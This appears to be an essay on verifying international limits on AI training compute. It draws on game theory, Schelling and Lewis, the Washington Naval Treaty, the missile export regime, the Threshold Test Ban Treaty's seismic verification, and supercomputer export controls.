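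Scher and Thiergart think that other countries could estimate how capable a widely used model is from its economic effects or by trying it themselves. For secret models, they mention spies, leaks, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and even stealing a model to test it. But they warn that two important uses, AI research and cyber operations, may be hard to detect from outside. OpenAI's Critical levels cover both, so the abilities that a capability threshold would most need to control are among the easiest to use in secret.

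Harack and colleagues propose a partial remedy: chips under inspection could be restricted to running models whose fingerprints match those of models inspectors have already tested. This works only for chips that the inspectors know about, so a capability threshold depends on finding hidden computing facilities just as a compute threshold does. It also requires control over copies of the models, because people can modify a model with relatively little compute once its parameters have spread.

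A capability threshold is harder to verify than a compute threshold. Inspectors would have to account for the chips under either one, but a capability threshold would also require access to the models and a test that the parties accepted.

### Agreements that could use capability tests

Capability tests are most practical for models that are already public. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, any government can download the model and test it for as long as it likes without permission. Governments can also test a model that is available only as an online service, though its safeguards may hide some of its capabilities.

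States could also agree to test each other's declared models before release and require stronger safeguards for any that crossed the threshold. A mistaken result would mean some delay or extra protection for a developer rather than the loss of the model, so the parties could accept tests that were only roughly repeatable. They could begin with abilities that are less sensitive to test than cyberattacks or biological weapons.

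A duty to notify would require even less access. Each government would promise to tell the others when one of its developers could no longer rule out a particular dangerous ability, much as OpenAI did with Astra. The others could not easily detect a government that stayed silent, except through intelligence and whistleblowers. But a notification would still be useful, since a government has little reason to announce falsely that it has built something dangerous.

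Capability tests alone could not support a ban on developing or possessing models above the threshold. To verify such a ban, inspectors would have to show that no declared model had the ability and that no undeclared model existed, and tests can show neither. If inspectors could enforce a compute limit, it would at least restrict the number of models that could be worth hiding.

Tests could still strengthen a ban verified mainly by compute. They could reveal that a declared model had the forbidden ability even though it used less compute than the limit. They would also give governments a better reason to act, because a cyberattack that both sides can reproduce is much clearer evidence of danger than a training run that exceeded its limit by 10%.

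## When an agreed line holds without a natural basis

Enemies have sometimes kept to limits that had little to do with how much harm an act would do. During the Korean War, American aircraft did not bomb across the Yalu River into China, though a bomb would have done as much damage on one bank as on the other. The other side did not attack American bases in Japan. A limit on training compute would have to hold between governments at peace, but they could break it without anyone seeing.

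### Why some lines attract agreement

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) started with people who want to coordinate but cannot talk. He asked a small and, by his own account, unscientific sample to name heads or tails, with a prize for matching a partner. Heads got 36 votes and tails got 6. He also asked where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had arranged no place. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. (They lived in New Haven, which may explain it.)

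Focal points are outcomes that people expect each other to choose because they stand out to everyone. A focal point usually also has to be unique. When people had to choose a meeting place on a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads went to four different ones.

Focal points also work when interests conflict. In another problem, the loser and the finder of $16 had to write down their claims separately, and both would get nothing if the claims totaled more than $16. A mediator had suggested $11 for the loser and $5 for the finder. All 15 people who played followed the suggestion.

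Schelling thought that much the same happens when negotiators can talk freely. Each side would usually concede a little more rather than lose the deal, and the other side knows it. To stop conceding, a negotiator needs a place where the other side expects him to stop. Someone who has come down from 60% to 50% can hold there, but if he goes to 49% the other side will expect him to keep conceding. He may have no better argument for a focal point than "If not here, where?"

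He applied this to war. A rule of "no gas" is simpler than one of "some gas", which leaves open how much, where and against whom. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) excerpts at length, he made the same point about nuclear weapons, arguing that if ten are allowed, there is no obvious reason to forbid an eleventh. He also held that only the threat of retaliation in kind enforced the rule on gas. Japan used gas in China during the Second World War, contrary to his statement that nobody did, but this supports his view of enforcement because China could not reply in kind.

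Schelling concluded that such limits have to be "qualitative and discrete, rather than quantitative and continuous". That counts against any limit set in FLOP, since the operation that takes a run past 10²⁶ is just like the one before it. On his reasoning, the obvious limits would be no training at all, or no run larger than those already completed.

But he was writing mainly about bargaining in which each side must convey its proposals through its actions. A treaty can include definitions and detailed terms. He also accepted that a line of latitude can serve where an arbitrary line is needed, because it is already on everybody's map. The 38th parallel in Korea was such a line.

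### Lewis's definition of a convention

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), built on Schelling's work to explain how people can follow a shared rule that they never agreed on. His definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out in full, concerns a regularity in how the members of a group behave in a situation that keeps recurring. It has five conditions:

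| Condition | Driving on the right | A compute limit between two rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone conforms | yes | possible |
| Everyone expects everyone else to conform | yes | only with trust or inspection |
| Everyone has roughly the same preferences about all combinations of actions | nobody wants a collision | doubtful, since each may want to be the only one with a larger model |
| Everyone prefers that everyone conform, if at least all but one do | a lone driver on the left is a danger to himself and others | doubtful for the same reason |
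| Everyone would prefer that everyone conform to some alternative, if at least all but one conformed to that | drivers would keep left if the others did | yes, if both could accept another limit |

All this must also be common knowledge. Everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

With two states, the fourth condition requires each state to have two preferences. It must want to keep the limit if its rival does, and it must want its rival to keep the limit if it does so itself. The second preference is safe to assume, but a state that lacks the first will look for a way to cheat.

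A limit that fails Lewis's definition may still survive, because he was not trying to say which agreements last. The definition does show why the rule of the road is so easy to maintain that police rarely have to look for people who secretly drive on the wrong side.

### The case for a conventional limit

A defender of a compute limit could argue from Schelling and Lewis that a line can hold without a natural basis, such as a critical mass, if everyone knows where it is, everyone can recognise a crossing, and reopening the question would be worse than keeping to the answer.

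A published treaty makes the compute threshold common knowledge, but governments may still differ on what counts toward it. If one government includes reinforcement learning and synthetic data and the other does not, each can believe that it is complying and that its rival is cheating. Negotiators can fix this with an annex that defines in enough detail what counts.

Recognising when a compute threshold has been crossed is harder. Schelling wanted a breach to be an "overt and dramatic act", like sending troops over a border. Seismometers abroad can register an underground nuclear test above a permitted size. But when a training run passes 10²⁶ FLOP, the chips keep running as before and even the engineers may not notice, so recognising a breach would require inspection.

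Schelling argued that armies respect a limit partly because they may not find another in time if it breaks. In a war, they could have only hours. Diplomats who have months to look for a new compute limit have less reason to keep the old one. The argument also assumes that both governments want some limit. A government that would prefer no limit loses nothing when the limit collapses, and a government may come to prefer that as larger models become more valuable.

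### Coordination and the temptation to cheat

The most serious objection is that an arms race is not a coordination problem. Suppose first that two governments want to notify each other of large training runs, and that the notices are useful only if both use the same threshold. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) restates Lewis with a game of this kind, in which players get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

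| | B uses 10²⁵ | B uses 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses 10²⁵** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses 10²⁶** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Once both use the same figure, neither gains by changing, openly or in secret. Now suppose that they have agreed to ban runs above a limit, and that each would gain from being the only one to exceed it:

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks it secretly |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
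| **A breaks it secretly** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B keeps the limit, A gets 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A gets 1 by breaking it and 0 by keeping it. A therefore does better by cheating whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both cheat and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping the limit. Lewis used the prisoner's dilemma as an example of a stable outcome that does not count as coordination.

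The second table does not depend on where the limit came from. Even if someone discovered a critical amount of compute, a state could still gain by secretly exceeding it. But the discovery could change the payoffs. A government that believed its own model would escape its control above the limit might assign a payoff of 2, instead of 5, to being the only one to cross it. A's best choice would then be to keep the limit as long as it expected B to keep it. Whether the second table applies therefore depends partly on what governments believe about the danger, and shared evidence could do more for an agreement than a well-chosen number.

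Repetition can also help the limit hold. Suppose the states face the same choice every year, and a payoff next year counts for 90% as much as the same payoff now. Each state keeps the limit until it catches the other breaking it, and after that both ignore it for good. Keeping the limit is worth 3 a year. If detection is certain, a state that cheats gets 5 in the first year and 1 in every later year. That is a weighted average of 1.4 a year, so each state does better by keeping the limit.

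If detection is uncertain, the cheat can expect several good years. A state must also allow for the chance that its rival has been cheating from the start, in which case it would do better to cheat as well. The last column gives the smallest probability of compliance by the rival at which keeping the limit is still the better choice:

| Chance of catching a cheat each year | Yearly value of cheating on a state that complies | Confidence needed in the rival |
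|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4 | 6% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 13% |
| 20% | 2.4 | 38% |
| 10% | 3.1 | no amount is enough |

So with good detection, states can keep a limit while trusting each other very little. The chance of detection has to be at least

(1 − w)/w × (yearly gain from cheating)/(yearly loss if the agreement collapses)

where w is the weight of next year's payoffs, here 0.9. With a gain of 2 and a loss of 2, this comes to 11%. But if a single year of secret training brought a payoff of 23 instead of 5, the required chance would be 111%, which means that even certain detection at the end of the year would not deter. People who expect one training run to give its owner a decisive lead are in effect saying that the gain is this large. Inspectors would then have to catch the run before it finished, which reduces the gain itself.

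The calculation leaves out false alarms. If inspectors had a 5% chance each year of wrongly accusing a state, and every accusation ended the agreement, the agreement would last 20 years on average.

Repeated dealings bring back the coordination problem, because states have to agree on what counts as cheating before they can punish it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the economist Robert Sugden's argument that tit-for-tat can become a convention in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though it doesn't fit Lewis's definition. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If two states drew the line in different places, each would see the other's ordinary conduct as a violation and copy it. A recognisable limit helps avoid this, even if it has no natural basis.

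Schelling suggested creating repetition where none occurs naturally. If two people each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other pays, whoever pays second is tempted not to. If they pay in many small instalments, neither ever risks more than one. Governments could begin by exchanging notices, then visits to a few data centres. This builds trust with little risk to either side, but it doesn't remove the temptation to renege if the last step is the only one that matters.

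### The Washington Naval Treaty

Britain, the United States and Japan were building larger battleships in November 1921, when the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a halt. A 1922 treaty then limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and each cruiser to 10,000. It also capped each navy's total battleship tonnage at 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

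No ship becomes dangerous at 35,000 tons. The ratios roughly matched the existing navies, and the cruiser limit let Britain keep some new cruisers of just under 10,000 tons. Japan had wanted 70% of the American total but accepted 60% in return for the others' promises not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific.

The negotiators had to define the ton and displacement. They chose the British ton of 2,240 pounds and a "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew and ammunition but "without fuel or reserve feed water on board". Leaving out fuel avoided penalising navies that had to cross oceans. Disputes over the wording still followed. One clause allowed up to 3,000 extra tons on existing battleships to protect them against aircraft and submarines. The United States applied it to two aircraft carriers it was converting from unfinished battlecruisers,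 bringing them to 36,000 tons instead of the permitted 33,000.

Other breaches were plain cheating. The treaty required the parties to report the size of new battleships and carriers but gave no one the right to inspect them. Italy built cruisers that weighed well over 11,000 tons, which British dockyard workers discovered when one of the ships, the *Gorizia*, put into Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion in 1936. Two Italian battleships laid down in 1934 were declared at 35,000 tons but weighed more than 40,000.

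Even so, the treaty did much of what it was meant to do. The navies scrapped dozens of ships, and the great powers built almost no new battleships for over a decade. Rivals could easily count battleships, which take years to build in well-known shipyards, but could not easily weigh them, so navies that cheated did so on weight. Navies also competed in cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number, and many built them right up to the 10,000-ton limit.

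The agreement ended because Japan no longer accepted a smaller navy than the others. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed two years later. It objected to the ratio, which decided who would be stronger, not to the lack of a scientific basis for the 35,000-ton limit. A single compute limit for everyone looks more equal, but it would have the same effect as an unequal ratio if one side already had better methods, more chips or a larger stock of old models.

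### The missile regime's 300 km and 500 kg

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary arrangement to restrict exports. Seven governments announced it in 1987, and it now has 35 members. They agree almost never to export a missile that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km.

The founders chose 500 kg because it was roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 km because it was about the shortest distance that would matter strategically in the smaller regions where such a weapon might be used. This reasoning explains why the range threshold is not 30 km or 3,000 km, but it would support 250 km or 350 km about as well as 300 km. A more skilled designer can also build a nuclear warhead that weighs less than 500 kg.

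Because the limits had a purpose, members could argue about what the limits should cover. Members take into account the trade-off between range and payload, since a missile that carries 1,000 kg for 250 km will fly further with half the load. In 1993 they extended the presumption against exports to any missile, whatever its range and payload, that the seller believed was meant to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

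The rationale did not stop manufacturers from designing missiles to fall just under the limit. Russia offered an export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 km and a warhead of 480 kg. The BrahMos, which India developed with Russia, had a stated range of 290 km until India joined the regime in 2016 and announced longer ranges. Having a reason for a limit's approximate size evidently does little to discourage designs just below it. AI developers would have the same incentive to stay just under a compute limit whether it came from theory or from negotiation.

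### Arbitrary lines in law

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "drive no faster than 90 km/h", from standards, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow explained the difference by timing: legislators work out what a rule requires in advance, while a judge works out what a standard requires afterwards. A rule is easier to follow and apply, but it prohibits some harmless conduct and allows some that is harmful.

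A ban on "dangerously capable models" is a standard, while a ban on training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP is a rule. Within one country, a court can decide what counts as dangerous, and its decision binds both parties. Rival states have no such court, and each would apply the standard to suit itself, which is a good reason to prefer a rule between them, even a crude one. The Missile Technology Control Regime combines a rule about range and payload with a standard about the buyer's purpose, but each member decides only about its own exports.

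Oliver Wendell Holmes, dissenting in the US Supreme Court case *Louisville Gas & Electric Co. v. Coleman* (1928), argued that the law has to separate day from night somewhere, even though any exact moment looks arbitrary. He would have accepted the legislature's choice unless it was "very wide of any reasonable mark". A voting age of 18 passes this test, as would 17 or 19, but 3 or 60 would not.

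Which side of the road a country drives on is entirely arbitrary, but a voting age or blood-alcohol limit is arbitrary only within a range that reasons support. Philosophers have also begun to treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Cailin O'Connor's proposal to measure it by how likely the outcome was to emerge.

A compute limit is like the voting age in that extreme values are clearly wrong but no exact value is clearly right. A ban above 10¹⁵ FLOP would forbid what one H100 does in about a second, and no one could reach 10⁴⁰. Serious proposals for a ban still differ by a factor of a thousand, and the choice among them decides which companies lose their next model. Drivers can leave the choice of side to chance because either side suits them equally well. Governments would bargain hard over a compute limit, and each could produce a respectable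 argument for the figure that suited it.

### Whether a power of ten stands out

Schelling ran an experiment that resembles the choice between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. He asked 41 people to name an amount of money, which they would receive if they all named the same one. All but three chose a power of ten, but only 12 chose the most popular amount, $1,000,000.

Roundness therefore rules out 3.7 × 10²⁵ but does not choose between the round numbers near it. Like the crossroads on Schelling's map, several stand out, so none is the obvious choice. Precedent does not decide it either, because European law uses 10²⁵, American state law uses 10²⁶, and China has adopted neither. Those figures also trigger paperwork, and a government could accept one for that purpose but reject it for a ban.

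Negotiators don't need a figure that already stands out before they meet. The mediator in the $16 problem made $11 and $5 stand out by suggesting them. Schelling thought much of the skill in bargaining lies in framing the problem so that a favourable outcome looks obvious. Whoever writes the first draft of a treaty has this advantage, and governments might give the job to a joint panel of scientists for that reason. After signature, the treaty's figure would be the only one both governments had signed.

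A government pressed to raise a limit of 10²⁵ could stop at the next power of ten, 10²⁶, whereas troops who retreat beyond a river may find no other obvious place to stand. Outside experts proposed that same step when they advised the EU to raise its threshold. Keeping to powers of ten may discourage small adjustments, but it also means that each concession raises the limit tenfold.

A limit set at the largest run completed so far would have no such neighbours, and it would follow Hughes's example of stopping at existing levels. But companies often keep their training compute secret, so the parties might not know what figure they were agreeing to. The limit would also preserve the leader's advantage, the kind of advantage Japan eventually refused to accept.

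## The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests as a verification target

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons. Like a compute limit, this was a negotiated number on a continuous scale, and each side had to judge from a distance whether the other was complying. By the 1980s the US government was accusing the Soviet Union of probable violations.

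Yield is the energy an explosion releases. A kiloton is 10¹² calories, about the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 13 kilotons, so the 150-kiloton limit allowed tests more than eleven times as large. A 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but it set no limit on the yield of underground tests.

### How the two sides arrived at 150

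Diplomats had been discussing a complete test ban since 1958 but could not agree on inspection. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, written before the 1974 Moscow summit, Lodal reminded Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that Washington insisted on visits to suspicious sites, while the Soviets would accept only monitoring from outside the country. A limit on large explosions made this dispute less urgent because seismometers abroad could easily record them.

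Such a limit had also become easy for the United States and the Soviet Union to accept. Roland Timerbaev (2007), a member of the Soviet delegation to the negotiations, writes in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that by the early 1970s both countries had more or less finished developing their most powerful warheads. Between 1969 and 1973 the Americans had carried out seven tests above 150 kilotons and the Soviets 18, but neither expected to need many more.

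The weapons establishments on both sides still wanted room to test. In June 1974, the US Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission (DoD and AEC, 1974) suggested a limit of magnitude 5.8 on the seismic scale and an annual quota of five tests. Soviet ministries wanted separate annual quotas for different yields, with one or two explosions above a megaton (1,000 kilotons), three or four of 500 kilotons, and further quotas for smaller yields. Timerbaev's delegation saw that such a complex scheme would need stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept, and that a treaty allowing megaton tests would be hard to defend in public. The negotiators finished the rest of the text in about three weeks and had it printed on treaty paper with a blank space for the limit.

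Ten years later, William Hyland, a former deputy of Kissinger's, told Timerbaev how the leaders had chosen the number. By Hyland's account, the US military had wanted 600 kilotons, but Kissinger thought that too high and agreed on 200 with Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister. Kissinger then decided that 200 was also a bit high, and Nixon proposed 150 to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. Brezhnev went into another room with two colleagues and came back willing to accept. Gromyko kept arguing for 200, since the Americans had already agreed to it, until the Soviet premier told him to sit down and listen. Timerbaev was not in the room and cannot vouch for the story. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the summit confirms that the American side proposed 150 kilotons and a single threshold.

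In this account, nobody gives a reason for choosing 150 kilotons except that it is lower than 200. A 160-kiloton explosion makes a slightly bigger cavity and slightly stronger seismic waves than a 140-kiloton one, and a weapon designer presumably learns about as much from either.

### From a tremor to a yield

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains how analysts estimated the yield of a Soviet test. An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth. Seismologists measure the largest swing in the first few seconds of the signal and calculate a magnitude:

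M = log₁₀(a/T) + d

Here a is the amplitude of the ground's motion in nanometres, T is the length of one cycle in seconds, and d is a correction for the distance to the explosion. They average M over many stations and find the yield from this formula:

M = A + B × log₁₀Y + bias correction

Y is the yield in kilotons. A and B are constants fitted to explosions of known yield, and the bias correction allows for the rock under the test site.

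The United States kept its values of A and B secret. The study does give a formula for Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust, in wet rock like Nevada's:

M = 3.943 + 1.124 × log₁₀Y − 0.0829 × (log₁₀Y)²

By this formula, the magnitude is 5.97 at 140 kilotons, 6.00 at 150 and 6.02 at 160. Doubling the yield from 150 to 300 adds only 0.22.

The explosions of known yield were American and French, so the formulas reflected the rock under those countries' test sites. The Nevada site lies in a geologically young region, where hot and perhaps partly molten rock absorbs much of the seismic waves' energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits the waves with less loss. An explosion there measures 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units larger than the same explosion in Nevada.

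That offset makes a great difference to the estimated yield. Suppose that B is 0.75, which is close to the slope of the Lg formula near 150 kilotons, and that the offset is 0.35. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula without a correction would overestimate every Soviet yield by a factor of

10^(0.35/0.75) ≈ 2.9

and read a test of 150 kilotons as one of about 440.

The American proposal of magnitude 5.8 would have avoided the conversion, since seismologists measure magnitude. But on the same assumptions it would have limited Soviet tests to about a third of the yield allowed for American ones. A yield limit applied equally to both countries, but it required a calculation that they could dispute.

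As a remedy, the treaty required each side to describe the geology of its test sites and disclose the yields of two past explosions in each distinct area, so that the other could calibrate its formula. But the exchange was to happen only on ratification, which the Ford administration delayed until 1976 to finish a companion treaty on peaceful explosions, according to the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*. The Soviets were using nuclear explosives for jobs such as making underground storage caverns, and nobody could tell such an explosion from a weapon test. The Senate then withheld its consent, partly because of doubts about measuring Soviet yields, so the United States went without data that could have improved those measurements. Many experts doubted the data's value anyway, because the treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields the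 other disclosed.

Both governments nevertheless announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit while ratification was pending, as the Federation of American Scientists notes.

### What a factor of two means

The US government put the accuracy of its seismic estimates at a factor of two. This means that if analysts multiply and divide their estimate by two, the true yield lies between the results in 95 cases out of 100. A test at exactly 150 kilotons could thus read anywhere from 75 to 300, and about half of such tests would read above the limit. Most readings would fall much closer to 150, as these ranges from the Office of Technology Assessment show:

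| Share of readings within the range | Factor of 2 | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 118 to 191 kt | 130 to 173 kt | 138 to 164 kt |
| 80% | 96 to 236 kt | 116 to 195 kt | 126 to 179 kt |
| 95% | 75 to 300 kt | 100 to 225 kt | 115 to 195 kt |

Robert Barker of the Defense Department told the Senate in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have a yield as high as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment called this kind of statement misleading, because it made such large errors sound likely. The chance that a 300-kiloton test would be estimated at 150 or less is under 1 in 40. The chance that this would happen with two such tests is about 1 in 1,600, and with three about 1 in 64,000. A country testing at 300 kilotons would also risk an overestimate, which could put the yield at 450 or more.

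Those odds multiply only if the errors are random. A wrong bias correction shifts every estimate in the same direction, so a government that knew its rival was underestimating its yields could exceed the limit repeatedly. The study therefore identified calibration as the most useful single improvement. Seismologists could already reduce the uncertainty factor to about 1.5 or 1.6 by combining several kinds of wave, and with calibration they expected to reach 1.3, the accuracy they had in Nevada.

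### The charge of likely violations

*The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published in March 1984 by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, asserted that the Soviets had violated the limit. President Reagan's March 1987 report to Congress was more cautious and described a number of Soviet tests as "a likely violation" of the treaty.

One argument for the charge was that several Soviet tests had produced larger magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons. Whether this meant larger yields depended on the bias correction. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and his colleagues used a correction of 0.35 for the six largest explosions at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986. They got yields from 140 to 176 kilotons, with an average of 153, close to the limit. With the value of B assumed above, reducing the correction by a tenth of a magnitude unit, to 0.25, would raise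 the average to about 208 kilotons, more than a third over the limit.

The US government had raised the correction several times, on the advice of scientific panels, as evidence about the rock accumulated. Each increase lowered the estimated yields of past tests.

The other argument was that the largest explosions at the Kazakh site grew markedly about two years after the treaty. It assumed that the Soviets had already been testing at the limit, so the larger explosions must have exceeded it. Critics of the charge pointed to a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and suggested that the Soviets might have moved their larger tests to Kazakhstan from their Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya.

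The critics' statistical argument was stronger. Of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974, about ten had best estimates above 150 kilotons under the less favourable assumptions. The same method put about as many American tests above the limit. Studies at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory found that the Soviets were observing some yield limit, and that the pattern of tests was consistent with 150 kilotons. Such studies cannot rule out individual tests at 165 kilotons, but they make a programme of tests at 300 very implausible.

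Soviet behaviour pointed the same way, though less conclusively. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let the Natural Resources Defense Council, which later challenged the IAEA's significant quantities, set up seismic stations near the Kazakh site. In 1987 the Soviet government invited American scientists to calibrate the site. Better calibration would have applied to past tests as well as future ones, so a government that had been cheating would have risked exposure.

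### Slight breaches

Some breaches were likely even if both sides were honest, because designers cannot predict a new device's yield exactly. The two governments agreed that neither would treat one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as a violation, though either could ask for consultations about them.

In 1976, Brent Scowcroft set out the American interpretation of the limit in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*. The United States would test devices with design yields right up to 150 kilotons, and its weapons planners would recommend ways to reduce the chance of exceeding the limit. Officials would review each slight Soviet breach to check that it was not part of a general attempt to evade the treaty. The American ambassador was to confirm the understanding with Moscow but not commit to any permissible size of breach.

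If the governments had defined a "slight" breach as a test of up to 170 kilotons, designers could have started to treat 170 as the limit. Leaving the word undefined avoided that risk, but each side then had to decide for itself which breaches deserved a complaint.

The Office of Technology Assessment thought that a violation would be likely only if a test's estimated yield reached about 180 to 190 kilotons. That range was in effect the verification target, while the permitted yield remained 150 kilotons. A country trying to cheat could not safely test at 185 kilotons, because the estimate might just as easily come out well above 200.

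Neither the treaty nor physics determined how accurate the measurements had to be. In 1974 American officials had considered accuracy within a factor of two good enough. The Reagan administration demanded a factor of 1.3, which was also the stated accuracy of a new technique it wanted to use, and many people thought the standard came from the technique. The IAEA had set its detection goals in much the same way, based on what its instruments could measure.

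### Measurement at the test site

The new technique, CORRTEX, measures the shock wave close to the explosion. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the device and lower an electrical cable into it. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable and shortens the intact part, so instruments at the surface can follow its progress. For a short time after the explosion, the wave's radius in metres is roughly

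r = 6.29 × W⁰·¹⁷⁵ × t⁰·⁴⁷⁵

where W is the yield in kilotons and t is the time in milliseconds. After one millisecond, the wave from a 150-kiloton explosion has travelled about 15 metres and the wave from a 200-kiloton explosion about 16. An error of a metre in surveying the hole can therefore throw the estimate off by about 50 kilotons.

CORRTEX also requires foreign technicians at the test site, and it cannot detect a secret test elsewhere. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismology, once calibrated, would be about as accurate without a permanent foreign presence. CORRTEX could provide that calibration because it gave an independent estimate of a Soviet yield.

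In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure one explosion at its own test site by this kind of method. The two governments then negotiated a new protocol, which they completed in June 1990. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2024) lists its main provisions:

| Planned yield of the test | What the protocol provides for |
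|---|---|
| above 35 kilotons | on-site inspection |
| above 50 kilotons | seismic and shock-wave measurements of the yield |

These rules apply well below 150 kilotons, so a state could not avoid inspection by declaring a planned yield just under the limit. In the text published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, the protocol also counts a group of explosions as a single test if they occur within a tenth of a second of each other and inside a circle two kilometres across. A compute treaty would need a similar rule to stop developers from dividing one training run into several.

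The Senate gave its consent unanimously on 25 September 1990, ending what van der Vink and Paine call a nearly decade-long debate, and the treaty entered into force that December. The United Kingdom had not signed the treaty, but a British minister told Parliament that it had kept its own tests within 150 kilotons for many years (Hansard, 1990). Britain tested in Nevada, and it also agreed to let the new verification measures cover its tests.

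### Which troubles came from the number

Because the number had no physical basis, officials could argue for 600, 200 or 150 kilotons and could settle the matter only by bargaining. The limit they agreed on also did not satisfy people who wanted fewer or smaller tests. In 1986 and again in 1987, the US House of Representatives voted to stop funding tests above one kiloton if the Soviets did the same and accepted monitoring.

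The long dispute over compliance came from measurement, since both governments accepted the 150-kiloton limit but disagreed about what yields the seismic signals indicated. Even if a physical change had occurred at exactly 150 kilotons, the rock at the Kazakh test site would still have transmitted seismic waves better than Nevada's, and American officials would still have needed to correct their yield estimates for the difference.

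The arbitrary number helped in one respect, because a test of 160 kilotons was hardly more useful than one of 150, and the governments could therefore tolerate small errors without conceding much military advantage. The Office of Technology Assessment advised choosing thresholds so that slight violations would not fall in a particularly sensitive range. A compute limit set well below any feared danger would have the same advantage, although negotiators would have to know roughly where the danger starts.

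The treaty is weaker evidence about how states behave when a limit stops them from doing something they want to do. It came after both sides had finished most of their largest tests, and it did not reduce the number of tests or stop the development of new warheads. Companies and governments that expect great gains from larger AI models would have a much stronger reason to exceed a compute limit.

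The comparison with compute also fails because nuclear tests can be detected from far away. In July 1985 a seismic array in Norway recorded a Soviet explosion of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away, and the signal was about 30 times as strong as the background noise. A test at the treaty's limit is 600 times as large. A state can muffle a small explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but the Office of Technology Assessment thought it infeasible to secretly build a cavity that could muffle more than about 10 kilotons. American and Soviet officials therefore argued about the size of explosions that both sides knew had occurred. A training run may produce no signal that a rival can record, so governments could disagree about whether it had happened.

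Even for a declared training run, errors in the compute estimate could be worse than the errors in American seismic estimates of Soviet tests. Soviet designers could not control the random part of the seismic error, which made cheating risky. If inspectors had to rely on a developer's own records of its computing, the developer could understate the total every time.

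## Revising a limit as the technology changes

A fixed compute limit loosens as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ within five years to keep the permitted capability the same. But a figure that changes every year is a poor focal point, because each revision lets the parties reopen the whole bargain, and neither can be sure what the other will accept next time. The IAEA has kept its significant quantities unchanged through repeated reviews, and keeping them did limited harm because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly.

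The United States restricted exports of computers faster than a set limit for decades, and it raised that limit almost a thousandfold between 1991 and 2002 to try to keep it up to date.

### Export limits on fast computers

In 1984 the United States and Japan, whose companies built the world's fastest computers, agreed to coordinate their exports. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, describes how the two governments at first controlled about ten machines by name. In 1991 they switched to a numerical threshold, under which a computer that could perform 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) counted as a supercomputer, and its sale abroad could require special safeguards.

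This measure, composite theoretical performance (CTP), depends only on a computer's hardware, mainly the speed of its processors and the length of the numbers they handle. Ignoring software kept the calculation simple. CTP measures speed, as FLOP/s does, so the export limits resemble a cap on the size of a computing cluster more than a cap on the total compute of a training run.

McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) describe the later changes in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. From 1996, the figures in this table applied to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, while military buyers faced lower limits until August 2000.

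| Date | Limit |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new measure) |

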